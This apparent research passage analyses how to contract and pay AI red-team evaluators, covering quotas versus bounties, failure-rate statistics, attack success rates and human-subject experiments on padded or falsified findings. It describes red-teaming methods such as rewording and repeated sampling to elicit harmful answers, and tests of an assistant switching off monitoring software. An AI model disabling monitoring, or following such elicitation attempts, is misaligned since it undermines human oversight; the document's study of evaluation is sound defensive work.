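Vigilant incentives reverse the result in the bottom row. A good auditor keeps the payment because its companies are safe, while a poor one loses it, so the good auditor earns more whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of being good, which is one unit here. In the top row, a poor auditor still earns one unit more than a good one because there is nothing to miss. Auditors can therefore grow complacent once companies are reliably safe, and Bova and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour sometimes returned for this reason.

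Combining the two schemes is risky. The market became unstable when Bova made 20% of the incentive adversarial, but not at 10%. Bova also warns against reputation systems that favour auditors who catch the most violations, because these act as adversarial incentives even if nobody pays per violation. A developer that pays flat fees but rehires whoever found the most failures would be running such a system.

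#### Who moves first

These results depend on companies seeing how good an auditor is before they decide how to behave. In a version called the inspection game, the two sides choose at the same time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the classical solution, in which the share of people who break the rules settles at k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection and r is the reward for a catch. If an inspection costs 1, half of people break the rules when the reward is 2, and a tenth do when it is 10. In this model, bounties deter violations but never end them, because inspectors stop looking when there is too little to catch.

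Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found the same pattern in a game between an AI that solves problems and another that audits it. A larger reward for catches raises the equilibrium share of aligned answers. Harsher punishment of the solver does not, because the auditor responds by checking less. The equilibrium is also unstable, so they adjusted the rewards during training, which cut a small coding model's hallucinations by up to 52%. A buyer of evaluations could likewise revise its payments as failures become rarer, which a fixed quota doesn't allow.

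The effect of rewarding enforcement depends on whether the inspector moves first. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows that when the inspector commits to a strategy before others act, a stronger incentive to enforce the law leads to more violations.

AI evaluation probably lies between the two versions. Developers usually choose their evaluators and decide what access to give them, so they have a good idea of how capable the evaluators are. But they may not know which tests an evaluator will run. The European AI Office wants its new tests kept private, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports keeping some of an auditor's methods private.

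Bova's argument also assumes that companies can be safe whenever they choose. A developer can decide to follow a safety procedure, but it can't guarantee that nobody will ever talk its model into giving bad medical advice. Where failures persist despite a developer's efforts, a good evaluator still has failures to find, so paying for them keeps working for longer. Bova therefore does not extend the warning to ordinary bug bounties, which companies run voluntarily and without being punished for the results. The warning would apply if a regulator began to penalise companies for what bounty hunters found.

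#### Whether misses come to light

A more serious problem with vigilant incentives is that they depend on the government finding out what auditors missed. In the model, it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a poor auditor's failure with probability m. If companies are safe only under good auditors, a good auditor still earns 0.2, while a poor one earns 1.2 × (1 − m) on average. The good auditor earns more only if m exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

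Governments are unlikely to discover nearly every failure that auditors miss. An accident, a whistleblower or a second evaluator might reveal a missed failure, but a rare one could stay hidden for years, and one that occurs only inside the developer's own offices might never become public. If one miss in ten were discovered, the payment would have to be more than ten times the extra cost of good auditing. In Bova's model, payments that are too generous also do harm, because auditors then hold back companies whose risks society would have accepted.

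Fines could help. If the government took back the 1.2 units and also fined the auditor 5, it would need to discover only about 16% of poor auditors' misses. It could do this by planting failures for auditors to find. Planting one in every sixth audit would catch just enough poor auditors, even if no real miss ever surfaced. Good auditors would have to find the planted failures almost every time, or the fines would drive them out of the market too.

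Vigilant incentives also work mainly by deterring companies from being unsafe, and reward detection only weakly. In the row of the table where companies are always unsafe, a good auditor earns less than a poor one, even though every miss is discovered, because a good auditor still misses 40% of unsafe companies and often loses its payment. An evaluator searching for accidental failures, which no developer can remove at will, is closer to that situation than to the one where the scheme succeeds.

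Bova also found that vigilant incentives reduced risk less with about ten AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

### When a quota helps

The 100-hour example has so far assumed a diligent evaluator. An idle evaluator finds nothing on a flat fee, but under a quota of 30 it finds 30 minor failures and stops. The buyer therefore gains 30 minor findings from the quota if the evaluator would otherwise have been idle, and loses the equivalent of 270 if the evaluator would have been diligent (the fall from 500 to 230 in the table). On these numbers, the buyer should set a quota only if it is more than 90% sure that the evaluator would otherwise do nothing.

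That figure depends heavily on severity. If a severe finding is worth 200 minor ones, the buyer needs to be only 50% sure. If it is worth fewer than 100 minor ones, the quota is the better choice even with a diligent evaluator, because shallow search is the better use of time. So a quota makes most sense when failures are similar in severity. For instance, a company might want examples of its assistant getting drug doses wrong so that it can train the next version to avoid them. If there are thousands of such errors and a pharmacist can check each in a minute, a quota of 200 is much like an order for 200 of any other product.

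Failures also have to be plentiful, or evaluators will run out and start padding their reports. To set a sensible quota, the buyer needs to know roughly how often the model fails, but that is often what the evaluation is supposed to establish. A quota carried over from the previous model will be too high if the new one is safer. A short paid trial would give a better figure, provided the evaluator doesn't work slowly during the trial to get an easier target.

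Easy verification is the main protection against false findings. Bova points out that auditors paid for catches may fake or exaggerate them, especially when companies are behaving well. If findings are hard to check, the buyer might fine evaluators for those that turn out to be wrong, but fines have drawbacks. In a model from *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), heavier penalties for wrongful arrests can make them rarer but increase crime, while penalties that are too light lead to sloppy investigations and weaken deterrence. An evaluator facing heavy fines might similarly hold back an ambiguous but serious incident and report only failures that nobody could dispute.

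A quota can also make auditors less lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess to the financial auditors who approved clients' accounts too readily before the 2008 crisis. Such an auditor can meet a quota with harmless findings, so a quota works well against leniency only when all failures are about equally embarrassing to the company. The paper gives more attention to changing who pays the auditor. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. Evidence on such alternatives is limited, and the paper recommends none of them yet.

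Buyers who want both kinds of search could write separate contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that employers should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, give the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives, and give the rest to another with weak incentives. A buyer with 100 hours of evaluator time could hire one evaluator for 40 hours with a quota of 20 minor findings, and another for 60 hours of deep search on a flat fee. At the original failure rate, the chance of a severe finding is 26%, the same as for a single evaluator with a quota of 20. If minor failures became half as common, the single evaluator would need 80 hours to meet its quota, and the chance of a severe finding would fall to 10%. With separate contracts, the chance would stay at 26%, and the evaluator with the quota would miss it by about ten findings.

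## What a count of failures can and cannot tell the reader of a report

If a contract requires 20 failures and the evaluator delivers 20, the count can't show how safe the model is, because the client knew it before testing began. The useful information is mainly how much testing it took to find 20 failures. A report that omits this could describe a model that fails half the time or one that almost never fails.

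### Stopping at the quota

When a contract sets a quota of 20 failures, the evaluator runs test prompts until the 20th failure and then stops. The contract fixes the number of failures, r, and chance decides the number of trials, N. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. People tend to read a count of failures as though the number of trials had been fixed in advance. If an evaluator decides to run exactly 400 prompts, the count can be anything from 0 to 400, and 20 failures suggests a failure rate of 5%. Under a quota, N is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that once a reader knows N, the order of the failures and safe answers adds nothing to the estimate of the failure rate.

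The best estimate also changes slightly. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, gives an unbiased formula that dates from a 1945 paper by Haldane:

estimated failure rate = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

If many evaluators repeated the test, estimates from the unbiased formula would average out to the true rate. For 20 failures in 400 trials, the formula gives 19/399, or 4.76%. It leaves out the last trial, which is always a failure because the evaluator stops on reaching the quota. With a quota of 20, simple division overstates the rate by about a twentieth on average, which hardly matters. The bias is much larger with a small quota. If an evaluator had to find two failures and found the second on trial 40, simple division would give 5% and the unbiased formula 2.6%.

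One advantage of stopping at a quota of failures is that it limits the relative error of this estimate, however rare the failures are. According to Mendo, with a quota of r failures, the mean squared error relative to the true rate stays below 1/(r − 2). With 20 failures, the typical error is less than 24% of the true rate, whether the model fails once in 20 prompts or once in 20,000. An evaluator who ran a fixed 400 prompts on a model that fails once in 20,000 would nearly always find nothing. But reaching 20 failures on that model would take about 400,000 prompts, which is feasible for an automated red team but not for a human one.

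The advantage disappears if the report omits N. Suppose a developer makes its model ten times safer from one year to the next. The number of prompts the evaluator must run to find 20 failures rises from about 400 to about 4,000. Both reports list 20 failures, so a client who compares the counts sees no progress. Had the evaluator run 400 prompts in both years, the count would have fallen from about 20 to about two.

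An evaluator may prefer to leave out N, since 20 findings from 4,000 prompts can look like slow work. Or it may count only the prompts it considers serious attempts, which raises the apparent failure rate. The formula also assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Human red-teamers learn as they go and follow up a success with variations on it, so for them the result is at best a rough average of how often their own prompts worked.

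### When nothing severe turns up

Reports often contain no severe failures. If a model fails severely with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no severe failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 400 trials without a severe failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75%. A rate of 0.75% would produce 7,500 severe failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a severe failure.

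Drug regulators already expect this calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 40 of the 400 prompts gave the assistant control of a server, the limit for failures involving servers is about 7.5%. The article warns that people can mistake the upper limit for an estimate, which makes an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The 7.5% limit may reflect the small number of tests more than the model's behavior.

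Under a quota, the limit depends on how easily the evaluator finds minor failures:

| Trials needed to find 20 minor failures | Estimated rate of minor failures | Upper limit on severe failures if none appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 4.8% | 0.75% |
| 4,000 | 0.48% | 0.075% |
| 40,000 | 0.048% | 0.0075% |

The model with the most minor failures gets the least testing for severe ones, because the evaluator reaches the quota soonest and stops testing. All four reports would list 20 minor failures and no severe ones.

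These limits are too low if the evaluator's method can miss severe failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on assessing medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If an evaluator notices only half of the severe failures that occur, the limit after 400 trials doubles to 1.5%. If the trials were all role-play prompts about medicine, they set no limit on how often the assistant fails severely when working with a server. For the same reason, the shallow search in the earlier 100-hour example gives no assurance about severe failures.

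### Test prompts and ordinary use

The figure of 7,500 in a million holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of the million uses, and they rarely are. Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate they measure is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use. But they may also overlook situations that users run into every day, so the measured rate can also be too low.

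Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what a model can do but provide only weak evidence of what it can't. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that red-teaming results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

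Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance was 19% with the most effective of the 25 rewordings. An evaluator would almost certainly have recorded a safe answer after trying only the original wording, but would soon have found a failure after happening on that rewording.

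### Estimating the kinds of failure still unseen

A client may also want to know how many kinds of failure the evaluator has yet to discover. The kinds that turned up only once give a clue. If many did, there are probably others about as rare that the evaluator missed by luck. If every kind turned up several times, the search has probably exhausted what it can find. The statistician I. J. Good turned this into a formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

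(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of findings)

Suppose an evaluator has 50 independent findings, and 12 kinds of failure appear only once. The estimated chance that the next finding is a new kind of failure is 12/50, or 24%. If the 50 findings took 1,000 prompts, the estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

Suppose a second evaluator, with a quota of 50, has only 41 findings when time runs out. Twelve kinds again appear once, which gives an estimate of 29%. To reach 50, the evaluator rewords nine of those 12 findings and files each as another instance of the same kind. Only three kinds now appear once, and the estimate falls to 3/50, or 6%. That is a quarter of the first evaluator's estimate, so the padded report looks more complete although it contains less real work. The nine copies provide no evidence about what remains because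 they were not independent discoveries.

Removing duplicates carelessly also ruins the estimate. If an evaluator lists each kind of failure only once, the formula gives 100%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the method to software that users test before release, and excludes such lists for this reason. Evaluators should discard reworded copies but record how many times they found each kind independently. A quota that counts only distinct kinds gives them little reason to keep that record.

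The meaning of the estimate depends on who searches. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, so his estimates describe what the fuzzer will find next. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use reports from ordinary users, so theirs describe what the next user will encounter. In red-teaming, the 24% is the chance that the same evaluator, working in the same way, will find something new. A different evaluator, or a patient with an unusual question, could have a much higher chance.

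Red-teamers also break the assumption that findings are independent, because they build on what has already worked. Some fuzzers do this too. Böhme ran one on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as the number of inputs grew. But red-teamers adapt more cleverly than a fuzzer and produce far fewer findings, so the estimate probably works less well for them.

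With only 50 findings, the estimate is rough anyway. It is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative one. When they simulated 50 reports of 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true figure in only 57% of runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee for the method. With 50 findings, at 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 74 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful. Guaranteeing an error of no more than five points would take about 10,000 findings. Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, but a client should not read much into a difference between 24% and 20%.

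The method can help even when an evaluator finds no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test input will expose an error. This works if the evaluator sorts everything the software does into kinds, because a first error would be a new kind of behaviour. Sorting a chatbot's safe answers into kinds would be much harder.

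### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate accounts for the number of attempts, which a count of failures leaves out, but researchers define an attempt in different ways. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft say that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They found that published comparisons often fail to meet one condition or the other.

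One study compared two ways of getting harmful answers from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The first succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the second on 31%, and the study concluded that the first was more effective. But the first method generated 392 answers to each request, using 49 settings, and counted the request as a success if the most harmful-looking answer was judged harmful. The second generated only one answer per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

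Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to a smaller version of Llama 2 and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though a different system judged those answers. An evaluator with a quota could also sample repeatedly, which takes much less thought than devising a new attack.

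Repeating a request is still a legitimate way to test a model, because users as a group also send the same requests many times. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests and compared one answer per request with 10,000. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests on the single try. After 10,000 tries, the figures were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. Both results are correct, but a client needs to know which one the evaluator is reporting.

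Mistakes in judging the answers can also create differences between models' measured failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models each fail on half of all attempts, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors tend to be false alarms for one model and missed failures for the other, the measured rates could be 60% and 46%. The requests themselves may also be flawed. One published set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Counting a helpful answer as a failure would inflate any sensible model's measured failure rate and make a quota very easy to fill. Success rates from red-teaming contests need the same checks.

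### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. It estimates each test request's chance of getting a harmful answer, takes the ten highest, and measures how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. After a mathematical transformation, the growth roughly follows a straight line, which the paper extends to much larger numbers of requests.

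They tested this on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous one among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was a factor of about 50. A developer relying on the forecasts would underestimate the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

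Most of these forecasts concerned the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. To estimate the chance of any harmful answer, Angell and colleagues altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. They could then estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from just 500 answers. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they closely predicted the worst cases among the remaining 70%. But the split was random, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make prediction easier. The method also needs access to the model's internal weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

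Both methods assume that future requests will resemble the test requests, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. The methods also need data on the requests that got safe answers, because the forecast depends on how close those requests came to causing a failure. An evaluator who stops at 20 failures and reports only those 20 discards most of that data.

### What to report alongside the count

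A reader needs at least five facts to interpret a count of failures. The entries below are for an invented evaluator with a quota of 20 failures.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Effort | 400 prompts, one answer to each, 60 hours of work |
| Stopping rule | Testing stopped at the 20th failure, as the contract required |
| Duplicates removed | Six reworded copies left out of both totals; the 20 failures were of nine kinds, four of which appeared once |
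| Severity | 18 minor, two moderate, none severe, by criteria fixed before testing |
| Searches without result | 40 of the 400 prompts gave the assistant a chance to switch off monitoring software, and it never did |

From this table, a client can calculate that the model failed on about 4.8% of these prompts and that the next failure had roughly a 20% chance of being a new kind. The rate of severe failures on such prompts could still be as high as 0.75%, and the assistant might switch off the monitoring software up to 7.5% of the time. If the contract had counted only distinct kinds of failure, the evaluator would also have to report the total number of failed prompts, because the formula for the failure rate uses every failure, including repeats.

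Effort can be hard to measure when people work irregular hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large red-teaming programme in which researchers estimated effort by dividing time into short intervals and counting a red-teamer as active in any interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length that best matched the totals to the hours some participants reported in a survey, and they calculated a margin of error. They also warned that these participants may have overstated their hours.

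Some researchers already publish much of what a reader needs. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the number of queries in advance and reports how quickly the system finds distinct failures, how severe they are, how many can be reproduced and how many are new. Experts check a sample for false positives. The paper also counts how many of six threat categories the attacks activated, but a low count could mean that the model resisted the attacks or that the system barely tried some categories. An evaluator can show which is true by reporting the number of trials in each category, including categories with none.

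## Experiments on people paid or told to find failures

Experiments have shown that paying people to make a model fail changes what they look for, and that giving people a numeric target leads some of them to lie when they just miss it. None of these experiments involved AI safety evaluators. In the most relevant field experiment on auditors, the problem was the opposite: auditors reported too few violations, and rewarding accuracy corrected much of this underreporting.

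### Writing questions to fool a model

Around 2020, many language models answered questions by picking out a phrase from a short passage. Researchers who wanted harder training examples began paying online workers to write questions that a model would get wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether this produced better examples than simply asking workers to write questions.

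Kaushik and colleagues recruited 984 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 741 of them wrote questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to fool a model called BERT, to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write with no model involved. All of them earned $0.75 per passage. Those trying to fool a model could see its answers and earned an extra $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five questions doubled their pay. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions.

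The extra $0.15 was a bounty. There was no minimum, and a writer who never fooled the model still received the full base pay.

To compare the questions fairly, the researchers matched them by passage. For each passage on which someone had fooled BERT, they took all the questions that fooled it, an equal number of random questions from the same group, and an equal number from the writers who had no model. The table shows how many of the 1,130 validation questions in each set began with three common words.

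| Opening word | Written with no model | Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | Written to fool BERT, and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

The middle column includes questions that failed to fool BERT, so it shows what people chose to ask. Writers with a bounty asked 30% fewer "when" questions than those without one. The further drop from 103 to 50 among successful questions probably reflects how often BERT got dates right. Someone who saw only the successful questions would have underestimated how much the writers had tested dates.

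Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the writers noticed what BERT was good at and switched to other kinds of questions. The ELECTRA group also asked fewer questions about dates. A few writers ignored an explicit instruction not to ask about the structure of the passage. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the text. Checkers removed most of these questions, but some got into the final data.

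A failure quota would probably also encourage people to move away from a model's strong areas, but good red-teamers do this too. The study paid $0.15 for every wrong answer and did not measure severity, so it could not show people giving up severe failures for easy ones. Only the writers offered a bounty could try their questions on a model, so the money and the feedback may both have changed what they wrote.

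Kaushik and colleagues then trained three models on each set of questions. Models trained on questions that had fooled BERT usually did better on other questions written to fool models, and worse elsewhere. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the ones that had fooled it. Training on random questions from the bounty group usually worked better than training on the successful ones alone. The questions that fooled BERT were a skewed sample of what people might ask, and an evaluator's list of findings can be skewed in the same way.

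This was early work on models far weaker than today's, and two later studies qualify it. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of a similar task. Workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, to be used with models that judge whether a paragraph supports a statement. Some wrote ordinary statements without a model, some wrote against a model that never changed, and some wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. On a test written by experts, ordinary statements were the best training data after four rounds. By round 20, a model trained on the statements written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary statements. But all the models did about equally well on other datasets.

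The statements written against the retrained model were also more varied than the rest. As retraining fixed the easy failures, the writers had to think of new ones and fooled the model less and less often, so a fixed quota would have become steadily harder to fill.

At least three other workers checked every statement. The checks eliminated 37% of the statements written against the retrained model and 30% of the ordinary ones, although writers earned the bounty only for statements that passed. People offered a bounty may submit more bad work, or statements that fool a model may also be more likely to confuse people.

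In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on only 2,000 questions from writers with a bounty scored 58.8 on a range of other question sets, against 52.0 for a model trained on the same number of ordinary questions. It is unclear why this differs from Kaushik's result, though the two studies used different passages and Bartolo's writers faced a much stronger model.

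The same study gives a reason to be wary of judging question-writers by how often they fool the model. In another group, an AI assistant suggested questions that the model had answered badly, and writers could accept, edit or reject them. Their questions fooled the model 4.0% of the time, against 1.9% for writers who had a bounty but no assistant. Yet a model trained on the assisted questions scored 54.3, lower than one trained on the questions from the bounty-only group.

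### Just short of the target

The question-writers knew that other people might check their work. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) studied how people report their own results when they think nobody can check them.

Researchers gave 154 students seven rounds of a word game, each with seven letters and one minute to make as many words as possible. They told one group to do its best and gave another a goal of nine words per round. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The researchers had set the goal at the level of the top tenth of people in a pilot study. Afterwards, the students checked their words against a dictionary and reported whether they had made at least nine in each round. They put their worksheets and reports in separate sealed boxes, but each student's last set of letters was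 unique, so the researchers could match each report to its worksheet.

| | Do your best | Goal of nine | Goal of nine, with $2 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Falsely claimed nine words after making eight | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Students with a goal lied most when they were one word short. Those who sometimes lied and sometimes admitted missing the goal had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted it. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit. Students with goals overstated their results much more often than they understated them. Carelessness would have produced about as many of each, so it does not explain the false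 reports.

If evaluators behave similarly, those with 18 or 19 findings would be the most tempted to cheat to reach a quota of 20. Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be especially watchful when employees are close to a goal or a deadline. A client could follow this advice by back-checking the last few findings before the quota more heavily than the rest.

Most students were honest, even with money at stake. The $2 made no statistically significant difference compared with the goal alone, and the evidence that a goal alone increases lying was fairly weak. Later experiments cast more doubt on it. *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised June 2026) found that targets alone caused very little cheating. Raising the pay for each extra unit of work or encouraging people to compare themselves with others increased cheating substantially. *Undesirable Effects of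 Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* (Keith, 2018) repeated a related American experiment with 101 people and did not find the expected effects. An unwritten expectation of 40 findings may therefore do little harm unless pay or a ranking depends on it.

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, used a similar word game to compare pay for reaching a target, pay per word, and pay for doing better than other players. In AI evaluation, these would roughly correspond to a quota, a bounty and a contest. People paid for reaching a target overclaimed significantly more than people in the other two groups, but all three groups made about the same number of correct words.

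This is the best evidence that a quota causes more padding than a bounty, but it comes from a word game, which differs from red-teaming in important ways. The students in Schweitzer's study thought nobody could detect their lies, whereas a client can rerun the prompts behind a reported failure. An evaluator's progress also usually slows as the easy failures run out, which might reduce the temptation to pad. In *Goal-setting and unethical behavior*, Nishioka (2018) predicted that a near miss would have less effect on people whose progress was slowing, and two experiments gave some support for this.

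Goals can also help a lot. Specific, difficult goals generally make people work harder and longer, and Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 1990 review of nearly 400 studies, most of which concerned the benefits of such goals. But these goals did not raise output in certain complex tasks, possibly because they discouraged experimentation. A quota is less likely to help with searching for an unknown severe failure than with collecting examples of wrong drug doses, because the search involves much more experimentation.

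Learning goals might work better than numeric quotas. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* reports that they led to less unethical behaviour than goals about results, without reducing performance. For a red team, a learning goal could be to work out what makes an assistant switch off its monitoring software.

### Paying auditors to be accurate

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to submit an environmental audit every year. A plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different system. The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to private audits in two industrial regions.

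To check the accuracy of the usual audits, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat some of the measurements near the end of the second year, at plants that had stayed under the existing system. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some measurements.

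Before the first year's audits, the researchers had randomly chosen about half the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
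- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

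The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those extreme readings were real.

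The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to reports under the old system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed then could have contributed to the rise.

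The Gujarat experiment rewarded auditors for accuracy rather than for the number of violations they found, so accurately reporting a clean plant paid as well as accurately reporting a dirty one. A payment per violation would also have discouraged under-reporting, but it would have given auditors a reason to call clean plants dirty. The result therefore supports back-checks and payment for accuracy, but it does not directly support failure quotas, even though the auditors had been reporting too few failures.

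Even the accuracy bonus had a weakness. Its formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the engineers', counting readings that were too high as positive and those that were too low as negative. An auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still get a good score.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report from 2013, gives preliminary results from the same project's test of more frequent inspections by the regulator. The project doubled inspections from about two to four a year, and the extra visits led to more citations for violations. Pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, although the count of violations alone would have suggested a clear success. Duflo and colleagues think the effect was small because the inspections were still several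 steps away from any real penalty.

Some of this should carry over to AI evaluation. Developers often choose and pay their evaluators, as the plants did, and a client could easily repeat a fifth of the tests. But the auditors in Gujarat measured a fixed list of pollutants at known places, so the engineers could tell what an honest report would have contained. A red team has no such list, so back-checks alone could not score it on what it missed. The experiment is most relevant to evaluations that use fixed test questions, where the main risk is false reporting and the evaluator has less choice about where to look.

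### Missing rare failures without a quota

An evaluator may miss a severe failure because it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and others found that when targets were rare, people became readier to decide that nothing was there, although they could still tell targets from clutter just as well. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped. Planting failures in an evaluation might have a similar benefit.

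Some of these misses may just be slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

Finding one target can also make people miss another in the same image. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) showed in ten experiments that it also affects untrained people searching non-medical images. The effect depended on how common each kind of target was, how many targets people expected, and how much pressure rewards and time limits put on them.

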